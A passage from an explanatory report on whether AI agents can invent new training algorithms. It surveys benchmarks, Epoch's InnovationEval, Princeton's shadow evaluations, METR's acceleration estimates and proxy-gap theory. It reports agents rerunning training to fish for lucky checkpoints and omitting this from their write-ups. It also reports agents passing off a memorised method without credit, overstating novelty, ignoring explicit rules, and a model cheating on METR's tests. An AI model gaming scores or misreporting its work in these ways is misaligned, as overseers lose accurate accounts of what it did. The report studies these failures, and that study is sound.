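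AI4AI-Bench gives the agent much more freedom, letting it change the loss, the optimiser, the data or the whole training loop. Its ten tasks are working research repositories, each with its own kind of training, such as fine-tuning on examples, multi-turn RL, or making a model forget selected data. The agent has four hours and can check a proxy measure that takes little compute any number of times, but only its source code is kept. Chi and colleagues then run that code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model. They do the same with the original code. On their scale, an uninformative model scores 0, the original algorithm 0.1 and a perfect result 1.

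This design addresses a narrower question than the other two because it tests the agent's algorithm on the task it was written for. The proxy measure and the final measure sometimes share data. In a task about averaging the weights of several image models, the agent can test on 2,000 of the 10,000 images used to compute its final score.

### The scores

Goldie and colleagues tested three open models from 2025 on DiscoBench and compared them using Elo, the chess rating system based on who beats whom.

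| | Valid solutions | Elo, design tasks | Elo, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard implementation | – | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.7% | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 52.4% | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 892 | 931 |

On the usual Elo scale, a 146-point gap means DeepSeek-V3.2 would beat the standard implementation on a held-out dataset about 30% of the time. Failed attempts carry no penalty in comparisons with the standard code, so they don't explain the gap. When Goldie and colleagues kept running the single-module tasks until each model had three valid solutions, the standard code still had the highest rating.

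The human baselines in DiscoBench are not strong. They are well-known algorithms that are often not the best choice for the dataset, and an agent could have matched them by writing them out from memory. Many attempts failed to produce valid code, usually because of syntax errors or because the code assumed the exact dimensions of the design datasets. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced valid code in 71.3% of attempts when it had to write one module, but in only 40.5% when it had to write all of them. Much of what DiscoBench measured in these models was therefore the ability to write working research code, which has improved a great deal since.

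The models in *MLS-Bench* were stronger. The best human methods averaged 42.6, and the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro was close behind with 34.9, and GPT-5.4 scored 27.8. The averages hide large differences between areas:

| Area | Best human methods | Best agent, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation and theory | 41.3 | 50.1 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Robotics | 41.7 | 45.6 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
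| Deep learning | 41.3 | 44.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Language models | 43.7 | 43.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.2 | 28.2 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| AI for science | 43.3 | 34.4 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Agents and human methods tied on language models. Picking the best of five agents separately in each area also slightly inflates the agents' results, because the top score is partly luck. But in optimisation, which includes optimisers and hyperparameter search, three of the five agents scored above the human methods, so luck can't fully explain the agents' lead there. Human methods stayed ahead in the other eight areas, including reinforcement learning, where DeepMind's meta-gradient search had succeeded.

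Newer models have done better. In July 2026, Kimi (2026) published scores on MLS-Bench-Lite, a subset of 30 tasks, in the announcement of its own model Kimi K3:

| Model | MLS-Bench-Lite, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 49.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.5 |

These scores do not show that agents had overtaken people by the summer, because Claude Fable 5's 49.9 covers 30 tasks while the human 42.6 covers all 140, and Kimi gives no human figure for the 30. The models also ran in three different coding environments, with no stated limit on tests. Still, a score of 50 on any single measure is defined as the level of the best human method, so an average of 49.9 suggests that Claude Fable 5 was at least close to the human methods on these tasks. The rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in the same environment,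 also shows how quickly such scores go out of date.

AI4AI-Bench covers models from the same summer. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.191 and Kimi K3 with 0.174. The mean of all 290 attempts was 0.166, higher than the original code's score of 0.1. Chi and colleagues stress how far this mean is from a perfect score, but the comparison with the original code is more useful because a perfect score is impossible on several tasks. In the pruning task, for instance, it requires a perplexity of 1, which means predicting every word of a text with certainty.

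The typical attempt gained much less than the average. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent's code did worse than the original or produced no model. About two thirds of these scored between 0.09 and 0.1, which is close to the original, and the shortfall could easily be chance because each submission had only one scored run. A few very large gains on two tasks pull the average up. The best single configuration, Claude Opus 5 at medium effort, would average 0.209 instead of 0.288 without its perfect score on one of those tasks.

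AI4AI-Bench doesn't compare agents with human designers. No researcher worked under the same four-hour limit, and Chi and colleagues say that their baseline isn't a measure of how well a human expert would do.

None of these comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the newer models that GitSwarm and OPAL used.

### Searching harder on the visible tasks

DiscoBench gives weak evidence that agents overfit their algorithms to the design tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed the standard code by 98 points on the design tasks and by 146 on the held-out ones, and Devstral 2 also fell further behind on the held-out tasks. But GPT-OSS 120B's gap narrowed from 237 points to 213. The comparison covers only three models, and the margins of error are fairly wide.

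In a second, more informative experiment by Goldie and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the instructions for a DeepSeek-V3.2 agent 30 times, using the results of earlier attempts. In one version, all 30 rewrites used a single discovery task, and in the others they used 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The ratings below compare the four resulting prompts with each other, so they can't be compared with the DiscoBench ratings above.

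| Tasks used for tuning | Elo, design datasets | Elo, held-out datasets | Elo, held-out datasets in new fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

Each increase in the variety of tuning tasks improved results on held-out datasets. The prompt tuned on one task was full of advice specific to that task, while the one tuned on 30 contained general advice about machine learning. The advantage of 30 tasks over one is well outside the margin of error in fields used for tuning, but it is smaller in other fields, where the margins of error overlap slightly. Some of the gain comes from fewer crashes, since crashes count against a model in these ratings.

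The prompt tuned on five tasks performed best on the design datasets but came third of four on held-out datasets.

*MLS-Bench* tested a much more intensive search by running OpenEvolve, an open-source program that evolves code in the manner of AlphaEvolve, and showing it only two of the three settings in each task. The study also trained a smaller language model directly on the feedback from two tasks, again with one setting hidden. In both cases, the extra search maintained or raised the scores on the visible settings but lowered the score on the hidden one.

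Ordinary use of the benchmark did not have this effect. The researchers marked one setting in each task as unlike the others and tracked results on it from the agent's first proposal to its last. For most models, especially the strong ones, the gap between that setting and the rest shrank. A few rounds of revision based on results can evidently improve an algorithm in general, whereas a search through hundreds of candidates can produce one that suits only the visible settings. These experiments covered a handful of quick tasks, so they don't establish how much search it takes before that happens. The prompt experiment suggests that it takes more when variety is added.

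### What the agents changed

An agent can beat a human method without inventing anything. Experts on the *MLS-Bench* team read a selection of submissions and found that most of the "new" methods recombined parts of the human methods the agents had been shown. Truly new components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why they should help. GPT-5.4 tried the most unusual structures but tended to exaggerate their novelty. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to tune carefully and wrote the cleanest code. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus mostly searched over hyperparameters and described the result as a discovery.

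A comparison of the code supports the same conclusion. The researchers measured how closely each submission resembled each human method and used this to predict its score. Submissions that looked more like the strong human methods scored higher. For the three weakest models, this relationship was statistically significant even within a single model's submissions, which suggests their success depended largely on how well they copied those methods.

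Combining existing ideas can produce real improvements. Human researchers do it all the time, and POISE found its best variant of GRPO this way. The finding matters more for forecasts, because if agents mostly recombine published ideas, their progress depends on how many useful combinations remain.

Chi and colleagues used a language model to sort the changes in 263 submissions to AI4AI-Bench. In 141 of them, the agent changed only how it ran the training, such as the training time, the learning rate or which checkpoint to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, through its loss, its update rule, its data or the signal it learns from. These 122 scored an average of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest.

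That difference doesn't prove that changing the learning algorithm causes better results, because stronger agents also changed it more often. When models reasoned more, the share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Part of that rise is because agents at the lowest reasoning settings more often failed to submit anything that worked.

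Some of the biggest gains came from replacing RL rather than improving it. One repository trains a language model by RL to solve Sokoban puzzles, and its original code solved 17% of the test puzzles. Five of the 29 configurations reached 100%. Those agents dropped RL, generated large numbers of puzzles, labelled each step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. The rules allowed this, and an engineer who needed a Sokoban player should do the same. But this approach requires a way to compute the correct moves in advance, and people use RL mostly for problems where they have no way to compute the answers.

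In the pruning task, the original method deletes 70% of a language model's weights in one pass and does no training afterwards, which leaves a perplexity of 53.4. One agent selected the weights differently and then retrained the pruned model to copy the original one. This lowered the perplexity to about 13, which scores about 0.42 on the benchmark's logarithmic scale. The practical gain is large, but the two methods were not matched for compute because only the agent's version included retraining.

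Results on the weight-averaging task were less dramatic. The original code takes a plain average of 72 image models. One agent first rebuilt the test to run in 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, then compared five ways of combining the models. In the agent's own tests, an optimised mixture reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the plain average. "Greedy soup", an established recipe that adds models one at a time and keeps those that help, reached 70.25%. The agent's experiments were good, but they showed that a known human method was hard to beat.

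### Do tight limits hide what agents can do?

*MLS-Bench* allows agents three experiments, after which no researcher would expect to have invented a better optimiser. The human methods it compares them with came out of years of trial and error by many people. The agents were also still improving when they had to stop. Between the first test and the final submission, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 28.1 to 36.0, and the other four models gained between 6.7 and 8.4 points. A little of this may be luck, because the agent chooses which of its test results to submit. Other evidence suggests that agents make use of more time. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) found that agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best performance on a set of AI research tasks.

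A DiscoBench agent that starts from working code instead of empty files produces valid solutions 92.4% of the time, up from 75.4%, and its rating rises by about 200 points. But the algorithms it writes often stay close to the original, which makes it harder to tell whether agents can design algorithms themselves. Starting from empty files makes that easier to judge, though it understates how useful agents would be in practice.

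The *MLS-Bench* researchers loosened several of their limits to see what would happen:

- More attempts. Taking many first proposals from Gemini 3.1 Pro, or giving it more rounds of experiments, raised scores on easier tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. On a harder deep-learning task it never reached the best human method.
- A wider editable region. Agents often used the extra freedom to change code that had nothing to do with the problem, and their results got worse.
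- More information. Web search, detailed explanations of the human methods and textbook theory brought modest gains, which agents could match just by revising their work in the ordinary way.
- Freedom to plan experiments. In five language-model training tasks, agents could trade two of their three full-size runs for as many as 20 smaller ones, with models from 51 million to 345 million parameters. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the budget. Claude Opus 4.6 spent heavily and did worse.

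These results are evidence against the idea that the agents of early 2026 would have found good algorithms if they had been given more turns. The agents lacked judgement about which experiments to run and how far to trust a small one. The last experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, though. It let agents divide up roughly the same amount of compute differently, so it can't show what they would have done with ten times as much. The agents also had to do something that people find hard, since small runs often rank optimisers differently from large ones.

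All the loosened tests used models that newer ones have surpassed, and judgement about experiments could improve between generations. The July 2026 scores are consistent with such an improvement, but also with the simpler explanation that the coding environments let the models experiment more. Repeating the same tasks with current models, first with three tests and then with several hundred, would distinguish these explanations. At least one setting would have to stay hidden from the models throughout, because the longer search would otherwise be rewarded for fitting the visible settings.

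## Can AI agents invent a new training method from start to finish?

DiscoBench, MLS-Bench and AI4AI-Bench all give an agent a defined task and little time. Someone who invents a training method must also come up with an idea worth testing and decide whether a bad result means that the idea is wrong or only that the experiment was flawed. In 2026, two research groups tested whether agents could do all of this alone, and the agents failed both tests. In the same year, evidence from inside Anthropic and OpenAI suggested that AI research was speeding up, with a lot of help from AI.

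### The human method to be matched

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test built by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. An agent has to discover a technique that improves a model as much as one from a recent paper by human researchers, without having seen the paper. In the first round, the technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), published in January 2026.

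SDPO, like GRPO, is an RL method for language models, and it addresses one of GRPO's weaknesses. GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage, so when a program fails because of one wrong symbol, GRPO discourages the correct lines as much as the faulty one.

SDPO uses the feedback that comes with a failure:

1. The model writes an answer y to a problem x.
2. The environment returns feedback f, such as the error message from a failed program. A correct answer from another attempt can also serve as feedback.
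3. The same model reads the problem again, this time with the feedback, and works out how likely it would now be to write each token of its old answer.
4. Training moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards its predictions with it.

The loss adds up the differences over all positions t in the answer:

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π̄(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

Here y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t, and the bar means that training treats the second set of probabilities as a fixed target. Distillation usually means training one model to imitate another, called the teacher. In SDPO, the teacher is the same model with more information.

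For example, suppose a loop in a program runs one step too far. Without feedback, the model gives "≤" a probability of 0.8 and "<" a probability of 0.2. With the error message in its context, it gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The KL divergence at that token is 0.53, and it is close to zero at tokens where the message barely changes the model's probabilities. Nearly all of the correction therefore applies to the mistaken token.

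The idea is simple to state and uses only standard parts, so it is a reasonable target for an agent that knows the earlier literature.

### What the agents did with 3,000 GPU-hours

Epoch gave two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Post-training is everything done to a language model after it has learned to predict text. The agents had no internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results, and they could continue until they succeeded or gave up. *MLS-Bench* had allowed only three experiments, so a lack of compute would be a much less plausible explanation for failure in Epoch's test.

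| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, 15% after adjustment |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training data | The highest score, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably from training data | Below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5, second test | Full text of the paper | Below SDPO |

Sol's two figures differ mainly because its method made training much slower. If SDPO had raised a score by 10 points, Sol's method would have raised it by 3.5 points with the extra training time. The part of the method that counted under the task's rules would have raised it by only 1.5 points, in about the same time as SDPO. The lower figure is the better guide for anyone paying for the training. Sol probably didn't invent what produced even this small gain, since Owen and Bye think it copied earlier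 methods it had access to.

The last three rows of the table are a different kind of test. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch was finishing the study, both showed signs of having memorised details of the SDPO paper. Astra searched the starting code for the word "SDPO" and built its method from a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but it did not mention SDPO or any other earlier work as the basis of the method in its write-up. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments gave negative results. It presented another change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to the score.

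Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as coming up with them, remains a bottleneck for the agents. I put a little less weight on this conclusion than on the main result, because people also often fail to reproduce published gains.

### Reruns to catch a lucky result

When Sol and Fable 5 stopped making progress, both began to repeat nearly identical training runs. Keeping the best of several such runs can make a useless method look good, just as picking the best of many candidates can.

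The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved at different points in training). In its final write-up, it claimed an improvement and mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measures. Sol did not mention them in its write-up.

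Owen and Bye call this likely reward hacking, but they leave open how far it was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. They excluded the gains from reruns either way. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail without making clear that these did little or already existed. Few individual statements were false, but a reader who trusted the write-ups would have reached the wrong conclusion.

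Ten methods from an agent are worth much less if a person has to reconstruct what happened in each experiment before believing any of them. A retest with new seeds would have caught the inflated scores fairly easily. But it takes an expert who knows the literature and can test a method's parts separately to find out that a mechanism was old or contributed nothing.

### One innovation is a small sample

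The test covers only one method invented by humans, SDPO. Some good ideas are easy to find from the existing literature while others depend on an unusual insight, and nobody knows where SDPO falls in that range. Epoch plans to repeat the test with other innovations.

SDPO is also a high bar because it is a published success, while most human projects that spent thousands of GPU-hours and found nothing were never published. A typical human researcher with the same budget might also have failed to match SDPO, but no human team took the test. The result is therefore good evidence that these agents could not reliably replace the inventors of a successful method, and weaker evidence that they were worse than an average researcher.

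In other ways the task was easier than ordinary research. Epoch had already chosen the problem, supplied a codebase with a strong baseline, and defined the measures of success.

Epoch also needs a new paper to test each generation of models, because once a model's training data includes the SDPO paper, the task measures recall and implementation. Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. The 15% figure describes models from mid-2026 and could soon be out of date.

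### Two unpublished papers

In July 2026, a group led from Princeton addressed the contamination problem by using unpublished research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions. Agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute and model use, to answer those questions and write their own papers, which the original researchers reviewed. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent shadows the human study.

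The reviewers unambiguously rejected both papers. The team then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and found five problems:

- Poor judgement. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then quickly dropped them because of tests on low-quality or synthetic data.
- Unused resources. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent and hours left before the deadline, though the agents could monitor their spending and had been encouraged to use the money.
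- Weak responses to criticism. The agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the experts raised later. The agents added caveats to their findings and carried on.
- No real backtracking. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and neither changed its basic approach afterwards.
- Ignored instructions. The agents broke explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be.

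The first problem resembles Fable 5.1 abandoning a method that was known to work. In both cases, an agent had a good idea but rejected it because of a poor experiment. An agent that can't tell whether the idea or the test was at fault will discard many good ideas, and having more good ideas won't help much. The *MLS-Bench* agents also made poor use of their freedom to plan small experiments.

In some respects, two papers are an even smaller sample than one innovation with a numerical score. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and also that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could affect how they designed and interpreted the study. They recruited collaborators who did not all share this view, and the disagreements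 remained. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought the agents had become stuck on an early conclusion and could no longer use feedback.

One reader objected that the study tested the software around the models as well as the models themselves. The agents ran in OpenClaw, a research scaffold that gives a model its tools, keeps its notes and prompts it to continue. Keeping to a budget or calling a reviewer at the right moment may depend as much on the scaffold as on the model, so a better scaffold could improve the results with the same model. The objection plausibly explains the unspent money and the ignored rules. It explains less well why the agents dismissed promising ideas based on synthetic data, although a scaffold could force them to run a second test.

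METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, found a similar weakness with a different task. Its capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), extended METR's measure of how long a task AI models can complete, with length judged by the time people need. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Like an unfinished learning algorithm, a proposed evaluation has no score to guide its designer, who has to judge whether the idea is good.

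### What the laboratories report

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The figure covers all types of research and development, so a model could lead a large share by debugging, running and analysing experiments without inventing a learning algorithm.

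The speed of the rise has attracted more attention than its level. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the work already automated. InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations give some reason to doubt this, because the remaining work includes the tasks that agents failed.

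OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a brief prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol identified the training settings, selected the GPUs and ran the post-training script. This is skilled engineering that people used to do, but running a training recipe is different from devising one. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research. Sol cheated so often that METR's own measurement was unreliable, so METR based this judgement on other benchmark results and the long-term trend.

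Usage figures are even less direct evidence. Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI itself cautioned that such numbers don't measure research progress on their own. Neither do lines of code. In a discussion of an essay by METR's Thomas Kwa about Anthropic's code output, one participant wrote that their own team could now test more product ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before. Another considered a case in which researchers spend half their time coding and every unit of coding needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding took no time, they could at most double their output of useful code. If output grows far more than that, either the other work has sped up too or much of the extra code adds little to the research.

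### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. The main conclusion of their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

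Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the numbers:

| Quantity | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
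| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Perhaps about 80%, a guess |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The natural candidates are therefore better methods, better data and more productive researchers, and AI could have contributed to any of them. If an agent helps a person test a human idea in one day instead of five, it speeds up research and its contribution belongs in METR's 80%, but the resulting algorithm is still a human design.

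METR's findings on full automation agree with Epoch's. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) that METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

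Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other AI developers. Among other things, METR could not publicly describe its estimates of algorithmic progress, which bear most directly on whether better learning algorithms were behind the acceleration. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

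The redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement, but METR did some analysis of its own. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

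The acceleration may have another explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when large-scale RL for reasoning arrived and coding agents were still too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from RL later. If so, the main cause was a training approach that people had developed.

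This fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together, and METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. But METR, which saw internal measurements that nostalgebraist could not see, still guessed that AI accounted for most of the change, and the public evidence is not enough to settle the disagreement.

### A sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

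In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that the models had not trained on. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's perplexity on this code used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

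For a given training method, each further drop in loss normally takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. A sudden acceleration therefore means that OpenAI either greatly increased the compute or found ways to get more from it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Better learning algorithms are one source of such gains.

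But the timing also fits an explanation in which no AI invented anything. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it had a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. In this explanation, people solved the scaling problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research all at once, and then used compute that had been accumulating. gw does not claim to know this happened, but argues that other explanations should have to be more convincing. I think that is right, because a backlog would produce this kind of abrupt break.

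OpenAI also expects the larger algorithmic gains to come later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

Pretraining loss would not reflect some inventions because it does not depend on the RL stage of training, as Kaplan (2026), of Anthropic, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. SDPO works at that stage, so the loss curve would look the same if an agent had invented it. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, with much of the difference due to RL.

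Broader capability indexes do not show the sharp break that appears in OpenAI's loss. To explain this mismatch, METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, as Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### How can both bodies of evidence be true?

Research can go twice as fast without any AI-invented algorithms. Kirgis and colleagues appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

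1 / ( (1 − p) + p/s )

If agents do half of the work in a research project 100 times as fast and don't help with the other half, the project goes 1.98 times as fast. This speedup is possible even if people still choose every question, propose every method and judge every ambiguous result. If agents did 90% of the work at that speed, the project would go 9.2 times as fast, and the remaining 10% would take up most of the time. Inventing and judging methods could therefore become the main limit on progress as everything else gets faster.

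These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since METR estimated the growth of capability scores, not the time researchers saved. METR also reported no bottlenecks, such as compute or data, holding back Anthropic's progress at the time. That is evidence that the acceleration isn't about to stall, but it doesn't show that agents can do the parts of the work that people still do.

The two kinds of evidence also come from different kinds of task. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and RL therefore works well. The same is true of making an existing training program run faster. InnovationEval also had measurable scores, but the agents had to choose among many possible directions and do a training run to test each idea. The shadow evaluations had no automatic score for the finished work.

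Finally, the laboratories have stronger models than the ones in the outside tests, and far more compute to run them. METR's estimate for Anthropic included unreleased models. An agent inside a company may already have designed an important training method, and the company would have commercial reasons to keep it secret. To credit a gain to such a method, a laboratory would have to train comparable models with and without it, using equal compute, and show from its records that the AI system had proposed the idea. None of the laboratory figures above comes from a published comparison of this kind.

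## Why can a better score mean a worse algorithm?

A search for learning algorithms keeps whatever raises its score, so everything depends on how the score relates to what people want from an algorithm. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, describes this relation with two functions. The evaluator e is a score that a computer can calculate, such as the loss after five minutes of training. The true quality q counts everything that matters about the result, and nobody can compute it. The search tries candidates within a budget and returns the one with the highest e, without ever observing q. For a candidate a, the proxy gap is:

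gap(a) = e(a) − q(a)

Akhbari uses the absolute size of this difference, after combining several measures into one number. The sign also matters, because a search for high e favours candidates whose e exceeds q. The more candidates the search ranks, the more likely it is to select such a candidate. In an evolutionary search, the number ranked includes every candidate in every generation, so spreading the same budget over more generations may not help.

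The gap has a random part n and a systematic part b:

e(a) = q(a) + b(a) + n(a)

Suppose an algorithm with a true quality of 70 scores 80 because the test always overrates it by 6 points and luck added another 4. Averaging many tests with new seeds and new items removes the luck and brings the score down to about 76, but more tests of the same kind won't reveal the remaining 6-point error. Held-out tasks help only if they don't share the cause of that error. Akhbari notes that research agents have found shortcuts in datasets, such as always giving the most common answer, that work just as well on the held-out part.

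### When the score leaves something out

The simplest source of systematic error is a quality that the score omits. Suppose a designer divides a fixed effort of 1 between a property a, which the score measures, and a property b, which it does not. For a training algorithm, a might be the accuracy of the best run and b how reliably other runs match it. Both have diminishing returns, so the true value is √a + √b, while the score is √a alone.

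| Effort on a | Effort on b | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 1.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first three rows, the score and the true value rise together, so anyone who checked only those rows would conclude that the score is a good guide. Moving from an even split to a = 1 then raises the score from 0.71 to 1 but lowers the true value from 1.41 to 1. The largest loss comes in the last step, which raises the score by 0.05 and lowers the true value by 0.26. The example contains no noise, so repeating the test would give the same misleading result.

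The search by Sygkounas and colleagues involved a mild version of this trade-off, because it rewarded peak scores but not consistency from run to run.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that the pattern is very general. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and a machine optimises a proxy that includes only some of them. They assume that:

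- true utility rises continuously with every attribute
- resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another
- the proxy rises continuously with every attribute that it includes
- the machine keeps going until the proxy reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, its highest possible value.

Their first theorem is that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. While an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can lower it and use the freed resources to increase an included attribute, which raises the proxy further.

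The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising the proxy will eventually bring true utility down to or below any chosen level, however low. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must be compact, which means closed and bounded.) Diminishing returns in each attribute are a typical reason this holds. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table above, b stops at zero, which limits how far utility can fall.

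"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four values, none of which can fall below zero and whose squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible utility is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the proxy includes only two attributes, optimising it drives the other two to zero and utility reaches only 14.1. With three attributes in the proxy, utility rises to 17.3, but the omitted attribute still ends at zero.

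The theorems describe a search that can no longer improve one property without worsening another. Learning algorithms are often some way from that point, since fixing a bug can make a program faster, more accurate and more stable at once. The warning applies most strongly to long searches on well-studied problems, such as the five-minute autoresearch task, where further gains are more likely to make something else worse.

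### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

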